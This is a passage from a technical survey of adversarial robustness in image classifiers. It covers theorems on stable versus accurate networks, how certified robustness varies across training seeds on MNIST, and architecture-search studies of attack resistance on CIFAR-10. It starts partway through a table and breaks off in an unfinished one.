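|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 to 1.000 | (0.667, 0) | 0 | 19.1% |
| 2 | 0.333 to 0.500 | (0.400, δ) | 1 | 19.1% |
| 3 | 0.250 to 0.333 | (0.286, 0) | 0 | 6.8% |
| 4 | 0.200 to 0.250 | (0.222, δ) | 1 | 6.8% |
| 100 | 0.0099 to 0.0100 | (0.00995, δ) | 1 | 0.05% |

A single neuron that computes x₂/δ gets every example right. But an adversary can subtract δ from x₂, which turns the neuron's answer from 1 to 0 while the correct label stays the same. Bastounis and colleagues show that no other network of the same size avoids the problem:

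1. Subtract δ from x₂ for all the examples with label 1. Every example now lies on the line x₂ = 0.
2. Along a line, a layer of N ReLU neurons can bend at most N times, so it splits each straight piece of its input into at most N + 1 pieces. The whole network therefore has at most (N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)⋯ straight pieces along the line.
3. On each piece the output rises, falls or stays constant, so it crosses the threshold between the labels at most once.
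4. The distribution has a long tail, and new samples keep landing in new stripes. With enough samples, the correct label changes along the line more often than the network's answer can.

If the network was right on every example before the shift, all its errors afterwards are on examples that moved.

A stable network has to ignore x₂ and follow the stripes, which takes more neurons as more stripes appear in the data. Bastounis and colleagues describe this by saying that stable networks need variable dimensions. More data does not help a network of fixed size, because the network then has more stripes to follow. The network is too small to be both accurate and stable, whereas on clustered data the architecture can represent a robust network but gradient flow does not reach it.

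### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem's conditions are far from those of ordinary training. The constant C in the proof is at least about 4 million. With q = 1, the theorem requires about 4 billion examples for one hidden layer of 100 neurons and about 4 × 10¹⁵ for three such layers, while MNIST has 70,000 images.

The guaranteed number of errors is also small. With 4 billion examples and 100 neurons, the theorem guarantees that the adversary can fool the network on one example. As the number of examples grows, q can grow only in proportion to the two-thirds power of that number, so the guaranteed share of errors shrinks. A network could satisfy the theorem and still have a robust accuracy above 99.9%.

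On the striped data, a fixed network with about 100 hidden neurons can fit the first 100 stripes and give everything beyond them a single label. It classifies about 95% of samples correctly, and those samples stay correctly classified under any ℓ∞ perturbation up to 0.00004. It fails the theorem's standard because that standard allows no errors.

For 100 neurons and p = 1/2, the proof guarantees a stable larger network only if the distance ε is below about 10⁻⁶⁵. The bound is this small largely because the proof's constants are loose. By a rough direct count, 1,000 samples contain about 120 label changes, more than 100 neurons can fit. But half of all draws of 1,000 samples include one from beyond stripe 2.4 million, where the stripes are less than 2 × 10⁻¹³ wide, so no network, however large, can be correct everywhere within 2 × 10⁻¹³ of that sample. By comparison, distinct pixel values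 in ordinary image files differ by at least 1/255.

Ordinary training by gradient descent would also be very unlikely to reach the accurate but unstable network that uses the shortcut. If δ is 10⁻¹³, the weight on x₂ has to grow to about 10¹³, while each step changes it by an amount proportional to δ. Training that weight alone on the squared error would take on the order of 1/δ² = 10²⁶ steps.

The proof illustrates one way fragility can arise. Bastounis and colleagues point out that the successful network relies on a feature that predicts the label well but is easy to change, and they cite experiments in which trained networks do the same. Whether a particular dataset has such features must be tested empirically, so the theorem gives no probability for MNIST or CIFAR-10. It is also consistent with the robust MNIST networks that Tjeng and colleagues certified, although those have fixed architectures.

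### Stable and unstable networks of the same size

Network size does not always prevent stability. In *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023) construct data for which a stable network and an unstable one have the same architecture and both have exactly zero loss. Bastounis and Hansen, two of the three people who proved the fixed-size theorem, also worked on this result, which qualifies their earlier emphasis on architecture.

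Half of the inputs, those with label 1, are corners of a cube in n dimensions. Every coordinate of a corner is 1/√n or −1/√n, so each corner has norm 1. The inputs with label 0 also have norm 1, but at least one of their coordinates is larger than (1 + ε)/√n in absolute value. Here ε sets the gap between the classes. Both networks give label 1 to the inside of a cube and label 0 to the outside, but the cubes differ in size:

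- The unstable network's cube has its faces at exactly ±1/√n, so every input with label 1 lies on the decision boundary. A cube fills only 1/2ⁿ of a small ball around one of its corners, so even a random perturbation almost always changes the label, however short it is.
- The stable network's cube has its faces at ±(1 + ε/2)/√n, halfway across the gap. No perturbation shorter than ε/(2√n) changes a label. For n = 784 and ε = 10, this is about 18% of an input's norm.

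The two networks have the same weights and differ only in their biases. Multiplying the hidden layer's weights and biases by a small constant leaves both cubes in place but brings the two networks as close together as we like, so penalising large weights does not distinguish between them. Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues think adversarial training could distinguish between them if it checked all the nearby points. Under the fixed-size theorem, adversarial training cannot help.

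As with XOR, zero loss does not guarantee robustness, but that does not mean training reaches the unstable network. Gradient descent could not use this loss, because it compares labels after a hard threshold, which has zero slope. Suppose training instead used the logistic loss on the score before the threshold. At the unstable network, the corners have a score of zero and the other inputs have negative scores. If both classes are equally common in the training set, the corners raise the output bias more than the other inputs lower it. The first step would therefore raise the bias and move the boundary away from the corners.

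Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues also show that a network can be provably robust on all the available data and still fail on a later input. For instance, if 0.1% of inputs are fragile, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Robust accuracy would still be 99.9%, so the result matters most where even rare failures are unacceptable.

### Networks that exist but no algorithm can compute

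Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, study whether any algorithm can find a good network that provably exists. They consider problems in scientific computing, where the output is numerical and accuracy means the number of correct digits. For any whole number K above 2 and any number of training samples L, they construct well-behaved problems for which no training algorithm, even a randomised one, can compute a network correct to K digits with probability above 1/2. An algorithm can reach K − 1 digits, but only with arbitrarily many training samples. It is possible to reach K − 2 digits with at most L samples. They also describe conditions under which algorithms can compute stable networks, and construct such networks for inverse problems, which involve recovering an object from indirect measurements.

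Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić prove a similar limit for classification, again using the stripes. A small network can fit all the labels perfectly for any positive δ, but no network of that size can when δ is zero, because the shortcut no longer exists. Computers read inputs to a finite number of digits, so an algorithm cannot always tell whether δ is zero or very small. Yet the outputs it should compute in the two cases differ by nearly 1/2 on at least one example. For any randomised algorithm and any p below 1/2, there are training sets on which the algorithm fails with probability above p. For a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, 303 examples are enough to form such a training set.

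This probability is over the algorithm's random choices, which would include the starting weights. But the training set is chosen to defeat the algorithm, so 1/2 is a worst case and not a success rate for any ordinary dataset. Failure means failing to match the outputs of a network that nearly minimises the loss, so the result concerns accuracy on the training set more than robustness.

### Stability as an average

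The fixed-size theorem treats a network as unstable even if very few examples are fragile. Liu and Hansen (2025), in *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?*, propose measuring class stability, which adds up the distance to the decision boundary over the whole input region. For inputs between −1 and 1, a classifier that switches label at 0 has a class stability of 1, and one that switches at −1/2 has 1.25. If rational and irrational numbers get different labels on each side of zero, class stability is 0, because there are inputs with a different label arbitrarily close to every input.

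Liu and Hansen prove that for any classification function on a bounded, closed region, some network has class stability almost as high as the function's, or higher, and differs from the function only on a set of arbitrarily small volume. The network can also match the function at any finite set of points that are not on the boundary. Its size is not fixed in advance, and they leave open whether an algorithm can compute the network. Because class stability is an average, the far stripes have little effect on it. All the stripes beyond the hundredth take up less than 1% of the range of x₁.

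A large average distance can still require a large network. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) average this distance over the data distribution instead of over volume. They show that a classifier that fits noisy labels better than the true pattern allows needs roughly n × d parameters to have high class stability, where n is the number of training examples and d is the input dimension. For MNIST's 60,000 training images, that is about 47 million parameters. The result assumes that smooth functions of the input vary little across the data, as they do for high-dimensional Gaussian data. The bound is also weak when the best achievable error is close to zero, as on MNIST.

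Von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 to at least 99% training accuracy and found that class stability generally rose with width. Their largest network, with eight hidden layers of 2,048 neurons, has about 36 million parameters, under a quarter of n × d for that dataset. Test accuracy was only around 50%, which few people would call accurate, and the distances used to measure stability are upper bounds from attacks. They leave open whether having enough parameters is sufficient and whether gradient descent favours the more stable classifiers.

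## MNIST: the same network trained from different seeds

Tjeng and colleagues certified some MNIST networks as robust, so good solutions exist for these images. To find out how often standard training reaches one, researchers have to train one architecture from many seeds and verify every resulting network. Le and Cao (2026) did this for ten seeds in *Verifying Local Robustness of Pruned Safety-Critical Networks*. The latest version of their paper, retitled *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, concentrates on how much the ten networks differ. The seed results below come from that version, and the pruning results come from the earlier one.

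### Ten seeds and 100 images

Le and Cao trained small four-layer residual networks with AdamW, a variant of Adam with weight decay, and stopped each run once it classified 99.4% of the test images correctly. The ten networks have an average accuracy of 99.47%, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points.

Le and Cao then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 100 images per network, with a limit of five minutes per image. An image counts as certified only if the verifier completes a proof within that time, so a time-out lowers a network's score as much as a counterexample does. They do not report time-outs separately.

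| ℓ∞ distance | Average share certified | Standard deviation between seeds | Correlation between two sets of test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.989 |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.986 |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.966 |

The best and worst networks were 83 points apart. Le and Cao do not say at which distance they measured this gap, but it was probably 0.007, because the average and standard deviation at 0.008 rule out such a large gap and those at 0.006 barely allow it.

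Comparing 0.057 with 28.9 points somewhat exaggerates how much more robustness varies than accuracy, because the stopping rule keeps the accuracies close together. Under this rule, some networks trained for longer than others, which could itself affect robustness. The seed may also control more than the starting weights.

The last column of the table shows that networks with a high certified share on one set of images also had a high share on the other, so the differences come from the networks rather than the choice of images. Jordan found instead that most of the spread in accuracy between runs came from the finite test set. Le and Cao conclude that testing on more images would probably not reduce the spread in certified robustness much. Someone who trains ten MNIST networks and keeps the one with the highest certified share can therefore expect it to do well on new images too.

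This does not hold for every dataset. Le and Cao repeated the experiment with photographs of the surface of Mars, training the network to detect frost. They stopped training at 84% accuracy and used distances from 0.0003 to 0.0009. The standard deviation between seeds ranged from 4.9 to 11.8 points. The correlation between the two sets of images was as low as 0.31, so a seed that did unusually well on one set was often unremarkable on the other.

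Ten seeds are enough to show that the spread on MNIST is large, but not to measure it precisely. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval at 0.007 is 34% to 75% for the average and 20 to about 50 points for the standard deviation, which cannot exceed 50 for scores between 0 and 100.

Even the lower end is large compared with the improvements reported in the field. Le and Cao surveyed 11 papers on improving certified robustness, and the largest improvement was 9.85 points. None of the papers gives confidence intervals, so Le and Cao worry that many of the reported improvements are no larger than the variation between seeds. Their warning is fair, but their own networks had only standard training, and they tested them at distances where the certified share changes very quickly. Networks trained to be certifiable may vary much less between seeds.

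### How many of the ten count as robust

Because of the stopping rule, we can use the scores only to study P(robust given accurate). To count networks as robust, we need to set a minimum certified share. We can then use the averages and standard deviations to put an upper limit on how many networks reached it.

At a distance of 0.008, no more than three of the ten networks certified at least 50 images out of 100. Together, the ten certified 223 images. If four had reached 50, the other six would have certified at most 23 between them, and the standard deviation would be at least 22.6 points. The actual standard deviation is 20.5. The same reasoning gives the rest of the table.

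| ℓ∞ distance | Networks with at least 50 images certified | Networks with at least 90 images certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 7 to 10 | 0 to 8 |
| 0.007 | 3 to 8 | 0 to 3 |
| 0.008 | 0 to 3 | 0 |

So with a minimum of 50%, at least seven of the ten networks are robust at 0.006, and at most three of the same ten are robust at 0.008. The two distances differ by about half of one grey level in an ordinary image file with 256 levels. A paper could therefore say that standard training usually finds a robust network, or that it usually doesn't, depending on which distance it reported.

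Sampling error widens these ranges. With one-sided 95% bounds, seven successes in ten runs are compatible with a true probability as low as 39%, and three successes with one as high as 61%. Where none of the ten networks reached 90 images, the true probability could still be as high as 26%.

### Small differences in distance, large differences in the count

The certified share is sensitive to the robustness radius, so a fairly small difference in radius between seeds is enough to explain the standard deviation of 29 points.

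The calculation depends on how the radii of different images are distributed within one network. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) measured this for 12 MNIST classifiers common in verification research, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. For each image, they used binary search to look for the critical ε, the largest perturbation size at which a verifier can still prove that the network classifies the image correctly.

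For 11 of the 12 networks, the results were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the critical ε follows a bell curve. A statistical test that fails to reject this shape does not prove it, but the shape is good enough for a rough calculation. Under this assumption, the median critical ε and its spread across images are enough to describe a network's robustness at every distance.

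Suppose the certified radii within each of Le and Cao's networks have a spread of about 12% around that network's median, and the medians vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 12% around a typical value of 0.0071. A network whose median is 12% above the typical value then has 85% of its images certified at 0.007, while a network 12% below it has 18%. Over many seeds, this model gives the following results.

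| ℓ∞ distance | Average share, model | Average share, measured | Standard deviation, model | Standard deviation, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 84% | 81.6% | 20 points | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 53% | 54.3% | 29 points | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 25% | 22.3% | 24 points | 20.5 points |

The model has only three adjustable numbers and comes close to all six measurements, so the ten networks probably differ by roughly 12% in how large a perturbation the verifier can rule out. The count changes so much because Le and Cao chose distances very near the typical radius, where a small shift changes the result for many images. Under the same model, practically every seed would get the same verdict at a distance of 0.004 or 0.012.

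This also makes sense of a study that seems to contradict Le and Cao. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, trained MNIST networks from five seeds with standard training and from five with adversarial training, and found little variation between seeds. Their measure differs from Le and Cao's in several ways:

- **Distance instead of a count.** They measured the length of the perturbation needed to change an image's label, which does not depend on any chosen ε. A 12% difference between seeds stays a 12% difference.
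- **Attack instead of proof.** An optimiser searches for the shortest perturbation that changes the label and keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. This can overstate robustness, while certification can understate it.
- **ℓ2 instead of ℓ∞.** A perturbation within ℓ∞ distance 0.007 has an ℓ2 length of at most 28 × 0.007, or about 0.2.
- **A different standard of comparison.** Paiton and colleagues took a single image and checked how much its distances varied over the five seeds. They call the variation small because it is smaller than the variation between images within one network.

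Images differ a lot, so variation between seeds can matter even when it is smaller than variation between images. Paiton and colleagues wanted to check that one network per training method was enough for their study of decision boundaries, and it was. But their comparison does not give the number of seeds that pass a threshold, and neither does De Palma and colleagues' median over 250 trained MNIST networks.

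In their results, the training method affects robustness far more than the seed does. For one seed, 1.77% of test images stay correctly classified at an ℓ2 distance of 2 with standard training, compared with 68.99% with adversarial training, although both networks have an ordinary accuracy of about 98.6%. If a robust network must keep 50% of test images correctly classified at this distance, the standard network falls far short. The variation between seeds that Paiton and colleagues describe is so small that another seed would be very unlikely to reach 50%.

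Bosman and colleagues found that the critical ε also depends on the image. An image with a large critical ε in one network usually has a large one in the others, even though the 12 networks did not all have the same design. But some images that are easy to attack in one network need a considerably larger perturbation in another. The wrong label that the attack produces also differs between networks.

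The distribution of critical ε showed no statistically significant difference between training and test images, so on MNIST the fragility of new inputs is not simply a result of overfitting. Adversarial training improved the distributions in most cases, and afterward they were usually no longer log-normal.

### Robust, or only easy to verify

Le and Cao's scores depend on both how robust a network is and how easily α,β-CROWN can prove it. Several things suggest that time-outs account for a good part of the uncertified images.

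The average certified share falls from 81.6% to 22.3% while the distance grows by only a third. If every uncertified image had a counterexample, the radii within each network would be very similar, with a spread of about 12% in the model above. When Min and Vidal attacked an ordinary ReLU network on MNIST, doubling the ℓ∞ distance from 0.05 to 0.1 reduced its robust accuracy from 51.2% to 4.0%, which corresponds to a spread of nearly 40%. A time limit can produce a much steeper drop, because a larger perturbation gives the verifier many more combinations of neurons to search.

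The distances are also very small for MNIST. A convolutional network that Khoury trained with Adam classified 7% of images correctly under attack at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.2, almost 30 times as far as 0.007. Attacks can miss adversarial perturbations, and the architectures differ, but it would be surprising if Le and Cao's networks had counterexamples at 0.007 for nearly half of the images.

If time-outs are common, part of the 12% difference between seeds comes from how easy the networks are to verify. The high correlation between the two sets of images does not rule this out, because a network that is hard to verify on one set will be hard to verify on the other. Running an attack on the uncertified images would help to distinguish networks that are less robust from those that are only harder to verify.

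Le and Cao's pruning experiments raise the same problem. Pruning here means setting the smallest weights in the convolutional layers to zero, then retraining until the network is accurate again. With 40% of the convolutional weights removed, the average certified share at 0.007 rose from 54.3% to 59.7%. Le and Cao suggest that fewer connections simplify the verifier's search, which would raise the certified share even if the true radius stayed the same.

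The improvement could also be chance. With ten networks and such a large spread, each average has a standard error of about 9 points, so a difference of 5.4 points is weak evidence unless it appears consistently across the pairs of pruned and unpruned networks. Removing 80% of the weights had a much clearer effect. It lowered the average to 16.6%, although the retrained networks were about as accurate as before. If sparse networks are easier to verify, these networks must be considerably less robust to score so low.

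### Two seeds compared exactly

Without time-outs, a comparison between seeds would show only differences in robustness. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) compares two seeds and avoids time-outs by using a network simple enough to analyse completely.

Shi and colleagues used USPS digits, which are handwritten numerals similar to MNIST, reduced to 16 × 16 pixels that are either black or white. They trained a small convolutional network with sigmoid neurons to tell a 1 from a 2, then replaced each sigmoid with a hard step so that every neuron outputs 0 or 1. The resulting network is a logical formula with 256 yes-or-no inputs. They converted it into a special kind of logic circuit that lets a computer quickly count how many inputs give a particular answer.

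The robustness of an image is then the smallest number of pixels that an adversary has to flip to change the label. The circuit gives this number for all 2²⁵⁶ possible images together, without going through them one by one:

1. Start with the set of all images that the network labels 1.
2. Remove every image that leaves the set when some single pixel flips. The images removed have a robustness of exactly one flip.
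3. Do the same with the smaller set. The images removed now have a robustness of exactly two flips.
4. Continue until the set is empty, counting the images removed each time, and repeat the whole procedure for the images labelled 2.

The two networks had the same architecture and differed only in the seed.

| | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Average flips needed, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |
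| Average flips needed, all possible images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Flips needed for the most robust image | 27 | 13 |

Shi and colleagues emphasise the averages over all possible images, which differ by a factor of more than three. But almost all of the 2²⁵⁶ images are random noise that nobody would ask the network to classify. On actual digits the factor is 1.7, which is still a much larger difference than 12%. The numbers are exact, so a weak attack or a time limit can't explain the difference.

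However, two seeds are too few to estimate what share of runs would be robust. The more robust network is also more accurate, so this comparison does not hold accuracy fixed as Le and Cao's does. Only the first network would meet a 98% accuracy threshold. Replacing the sigmoids with step functions after training may also have affected the two networks differently.

### At the customary distance of 0.3

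Many studies of MNIST use an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, about 43 times Le and Cao's middle distance of 0.007. An adversary with a limit of 0.3 can change each pixel by up to 76 of the 255 steps between black and white, compared with one step at 0.007.

Mądry and colleagues trained a convolutional network with two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 1,024 neurons. With standard training it reached 99.2% accuracy. Accuracy dropped to 6.4% when they attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step and changes every pixel by the full 0.3 in whichever direction raises the loss. A stronger attack could only lower this figure, so the network fails any sensible threshold for robustness at this distance.

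Adversarial training of the same architecture gave 98.8% ordinary accuracy and much higher accuracy under attack, though the latter depends on how strong the attack is. The network correctly classified 93.2% of images under PGD with 40 steps from one starting point, and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. It therefore meets a 90% threshold for robustness under the first attack but not the second.

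One standard run is weak evidence about other seeds, but this one failed by a wide margin, which makes success from another seed less likely. If radii within this network spread as widely as in Min and Vidal's, its median radius would have to be about 1.8 times as large for half of the images to survive at 0.3. If the standard deviation across seeds is about 12%, such a network would be almost five standard deviations from the typical one and would be unlikely to appear in any feasible number of runs. This extrapolation uses a spread taken from certified radii in another architecture, and nobody has checked whether extreme cases follow the same bell curve.

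Mądry and colleagues also found signs that networks trained from different seeds have similar weaknesses. They trained a network twice from different starting weights, using standard training, and compared the direction in which each network's loss rises fastest at the same image. The two directions were somewhat correlated, while the directions for two random images within one network were not. An attack designed for a network trained from one seed therefore has some chance of working on a network trained from another.

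Network size also affects robustness. They started with a very small network, with 2 and 4 filters in its convolutional layers and 64 neurons in its fully connected layer, and repeatedly doubled its size. With standard training, larger networks withstood single-step attacks better, especially at small distances. Adversarial training with PGD left the smallest networks giving every image the same label, even though standard training made the same networks accurate.

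Mądry and colleagues inspected the weights of two adversarially trained networks that differed only in their starting weights, to see what a robust solution looks like. Both networks had nearly the same design. Each used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each of those three had a single nonzero weight. A filter like this computes max(0, αx − β) for each pixel x separately, so it outputs zero unless the pixel is bright enough.

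This works well on MNIST because most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, an adversary who raises a black pixel from 0 to 0.3 does not change the filter's output. Both networks also had very unequal biases for the ten digits in the last layer, and the pattern was similar in each. Mądry and colleagues think that some digits are easier to attack than others, and that the biases make the networks less likely to predict those digits.

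Mądry and colleagues tried to make a network robust without adversarial training by adding these features by hand, but a simple PGD attack fooled the resulting networks on every test image. So a standard run that happened to learn thresholding filters would not necessarily be robust, because its other weights would also have to suit those filters.

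## CIFAR-10: thousands of architectures trained in the same way

Le and Cao kept the architecture fixed and changed the seed. In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) varied the architecture instead. They attacked 6,466 networks, each with a different architecture and trained once on CIFAR-10 by the same standard method. The results show how much the choice of architecture can improve robustness without adversarial training, at least among designs of this type.

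### The networks and the attacks

The architectures come from *NAS-Bench-201* (2020), a benchmark for neural architecture search, in which a program looks for good network designs. Every network in it has three stacks of small identical modules called cells, and the networks differ only in what is inside the cell.

A cell has an input, two intermediate nodes and an output. Each of these four nodes has a link to every later one, which makes six links, and each link carries one of five operations:

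- a 3×3 convolution
- a 1×1 convolution
- 3×3 average pooling, which replaces each value with the average of its neighbourhood
- a skip connection, which copies the values unchanged
- "zero", which removes the link

Six links with five options each give 5⁶ = 15,625 possible cells. Many of these compute the same thing because of skips and removed links, which leaves 6,466 distinct architectures.

Jung and colleagues used the benchmark's existing networks, which had 200 epochs of standard training, rather than training their own. They evaluated one network per architecture on each of three image datasets, so the table contains a single seed per architecture for each dataset.

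They attacked each network in four ways, with ℓ∞ limits from 0.1/255 to 8/255. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, and PGD takes 40. APGD, which is part of AutoAttack, takes 100 steps and adjusts their size automatically. Square Attack uses only the network's outputs and tests up to 5,000 random changes.

### One grey level is enough

The table gives accuracies at a limit of 1/255, or one grey level. The first column gives the highest value any of the 6,466 networks reached in each row, so its values can come from different networks. The other two columns give averages over 100 searches for the networks a search program picked when it looked for the highest ordinary accuracy or the highest accuracy under FGSM.

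| CIFAR-10 accuracy at ℓ∞ distance 1/255 | Highest in the whole space | Search for ordinary accuracy | Search for accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.68% | 94.65% | 93.86% |
| Square Attack | 73.61% | 69.59% | 69.47% |
| FGSM | 69.24% | 63.95% | 69.10% |
| PGD | 58.85% | 41.17% | 48.27% |
| APGD | 54.02% | 18.74% | 23.18% |

The most accurate networks thus lose about four fifths of their correct answers when an adversary may change each pixel value by one grey level. Choosing the architecture for its accuracy under FGSM raises accuracy under APGD by only 4 or 5 percentage points. One network reaches a much higher 54.02% under APGD, but neither search usually finds it, and it may be considerably less accurate on ordinary images.

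PGD looks much weaker than APGD here. This may be partly because PGD, as Jung and colleagues describe it, pushes each image towards the label that the network considers least likely, which is harder than reaching any wrong label. APGD therefore gives the better estimate of robust accuracy, though both attacks give only upper bounds.

The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. A rough calculation suggests that if 20% of the images a network classifies correctly have a robustness radius above 1/255, only about 0.2% have one above 8/255. This assumes that the radii within one network follow a log-normal distribution, as Bosman and colleagues found for most of their MNIST networks, and that the spread is wide, with a standard deviation of 1 in the natural logarithm of the radius. With a narrower spread, almost no images would have a radius above 8/255.

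### Accuracy and robustness across architectures

Choosing an architecture for accuracy would raise both factors of the joint probability if the more accurate architectures were also more robust. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports rank correlations for the networks of Jung and colleagues at 8/255. A rank correlation of 1 means two measures put the networks in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Ordinary accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.891 with accuracy under FGSM, but only 0.322 with accuracy under PGD.

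If nearly all the accurate networks have robust accuracy close to zero at this distance, their order is mostly noise, which would partly explain the low figure for PGD. Useless networks can also distort the ranking. If the "zero" operation cuts every path from a cell's input to its output, the network gives every photograph the same label, so its accuracy stays at 10% under any attack. At 8/255 such a network would rank above one with 94% ordinary accuracy and 1% robust accuracy.

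Even at smaller distances, an architecture's rank depends on the attack. Jung and colleagues found that rankings are more similar across perturbation sizes of one attack than across different attacks. They also tested 15 ordinary corruptions, such as noise and blur, and found that the rankings for different corruptions were mostly uncorrelated.

Searching only for accuracy may even reduce robustness. *On Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compared architectures found by search programs with ones designed by human experts on CIFAR-10. The searched architectures were slightly more accurate on ordinary images but significantly less robust to PGD.

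### From the table to a share, and from a share to a probability

The share of architectures that are both accurate and robust is the number of networks that meet a minimum ordinary accuracy and a minimum accuracy under attack, divided by 6,466. The share depends on the minimums, attack and distance the reader chooses.

No network reaches 55% accuracy under APGD at 1/255, so the share of accurate and robust networks is exactly zero if robustness requires 55%. The share is also zero at every larger distance up to 8/255, since robust accuracy never rises as the distance grows. Under FGSM at 1/255, however, at least one architecture has ordinary accuracy above 90% and keeps more than 65% under attack, because the averages for the second search would otherwise be impossible.

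Let p be the joint probability for one architecture, the chance that it passes both thresholds when trained from a new seed. Each architecture has its own p, and the table contains one training run for each, so the share estimates the average p across architectures, not the p of any single one.

Suppose the share were 1%, or about 65 architectures. Those 65 might always succeed while the others never do, or every architecture might succeed 1% of the time and these 65 happened to get a good seed. With one seed per architecture, the table looks the same in both cases. If the 65 were trained again with a second seed, all of them would succeed in the first case, and probably one or none in the second.

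None of the 6,466 training runs produced a network that was both accurate and robust. If the runs are independent, the average probability of success across the architectures is below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence. The probability for any single architecture is much less certain, because each was trained only once, and one failure is compatible with a probability of success as high as 95%.

The share also depends on how one counts the designs. Several of the 15,625 cells can lead to the same network, so drawing the six operations at random would select some of the 6,466 networks more often than others. Weighting the networks by how often they would be drawn could raise or lower the share.

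Some architectures may already have been trained with a second seed. *Example Usages of NAS Benchmarks*, part of the documentation for NNI, a software toolkit that gives access to this benchmark, lists training records with the seeds 777 and 999. Attacking the additional networks would show how much of the spread between architectures is due to the seed.

### Which connections help

To separate the effect of wiring from that of size, Jung and colleagues looked at the 408 architectures whose cells have exactly two 3×3 convolutions and no 1×1 convolutions. These all have the same number of parameters. Their accuracy, averaged over all attacks, still ranges from 21% to 40%.

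The 20 best of them have several things in common:

- Most stack the two convolutions, so that one processes the output of the other.
- None has a convolution on the direct link from the cell's input to its output.
- None has a convolution on the link from the input to the second intermediate node.
- None removes the link from the input to the first intermediate node or replaces it with a skip connection.

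A skip connection straight from input to output seems to do no harm if the cell also has stacked convolutions. Jung and colleagues suggest that stacking makes a network more robust, and that a lone convolution from input to output makes it more sensitive.

The paper calls this a first observation, and the doubling from 21% to 40% may partly reflect differences in accuracy on ordinary images. Some of the 408 designs probably have low ordinary accuracy, for example because removed links leave a convolution unused, and a network that is wrong on ordinary images is also wrong under attack. Comparing only the architectures above 90% ordinary accuracy would give a better estimate of the effect on P(robust given accurate).

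### Predicting robustness without attacks

Attacking thousands of networks is expensive, so a cheap measurement that predicts robustness would be useful. Jung and colleagues tested two.

The first uses the Jacobian, a matrix of the rates at which each output changes with each pixel. Its Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The smaller this norm is, the more stable the network should be.

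The second uses the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input, a matrix that describes how the loss curves around an image. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends upwards the most. If this value is large, a small change to the image in that direction is enough to move it out of the region of low loss.

Jung and colleagues computed both numbers for every architecture, before and after training. Both numbers ranked the architectures by robustness fairly well for FGSM and for very small perturbations under the other attacks. The rankings no longer agreed with measured robustness at larger perturbations, especially under APGD. This is plausible, because both numbers describe the network only very close to an image.

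Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023), in *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, tested 15 predictors on the same networks, including these two. Most of the 15 need only the untrained network and one batch of images, and researchers designed them mainly to predict ordinary accuracy. Lukasik and colleagues fitted a statistical model (a random forest) to 80% of the architectures and tested it on the rest. The table shows R² for CIFAR-10 at 1/255. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 is equivalent to always guessing the average, and negative values are worse.

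| Quantity to predict | All 15 predictors | Most important predictor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy under Square Attack | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy under PGD | 0.65 | −0.31 |
| Accuracy under APGD | 0.66 | 0.002 |

A single measurement taken before training predicts an architecture's accuracy quite well but does not help predict its accuracy under APGD. All 15 measurements together predict accuracy under APGD better, but with an R² of 0.66, the typical error is still 58% of the standard deviation between architectures. Fitting this combined model also required attack results from more than 5,000 networks.

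The result varies with the dataset. On a reduced version of ImageNet (16 × 16 pixel photographs in 120 classes), the best single predictor has an R² of 0.64 for accuracy under APGD and 0.61 for ordinary accuracy.

### Architecture alone at 8/255

A robust design could lie outside the small family of 6,466 cells. Most programs that search for one do not test the architecture alone. *HERCULES* (2026) describes several, including AdvRush, which favours architectures with small Hessian eigenvalues, and RobNet, which fine-tunes its candidates with adversarial training before comparing them. In *Evolving Architectures with Gradient Misalignment toward Low Adversarial Transferability*, Operiano, Pora and colleagues (2021) avoided adversarial training but added a term to the loss, and measured resistance to attacks designed for other networks.

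*NERO-Net* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026) came closest to a direct test. It describes a program that changes architectures at random, trains each with the standard loss, and keeps the one that scores best on a combination of ordinary accuracy and accuracy under FGSM at 8/255. The search started from NSGA-Net, a design from an earlier evolutionary search, and evaluated 400 candidates in each of five runs. Valentim and colleagues then trained the winning architecture and NSGA-Net from ten seeds each. In the table, accuracy under attack is the share of correctly classified images that are still classified correctly after the attack.

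| | NSGA-Net | NERO-Net |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard training** | | |
| Ordinary accuracy | 95.55% | 93.47% |
| FGSM, ℓ∞ distance 8/255 | 39.73% | 47.88% |
| PGD with 20 steps, ℓ∞ distance 8/255 | 0.00% | 0.13% |
| PGD with 20 steps, ℓ2 distance 0.5 | 0.28% | 8.69% |
| **Adversarial training** | | |
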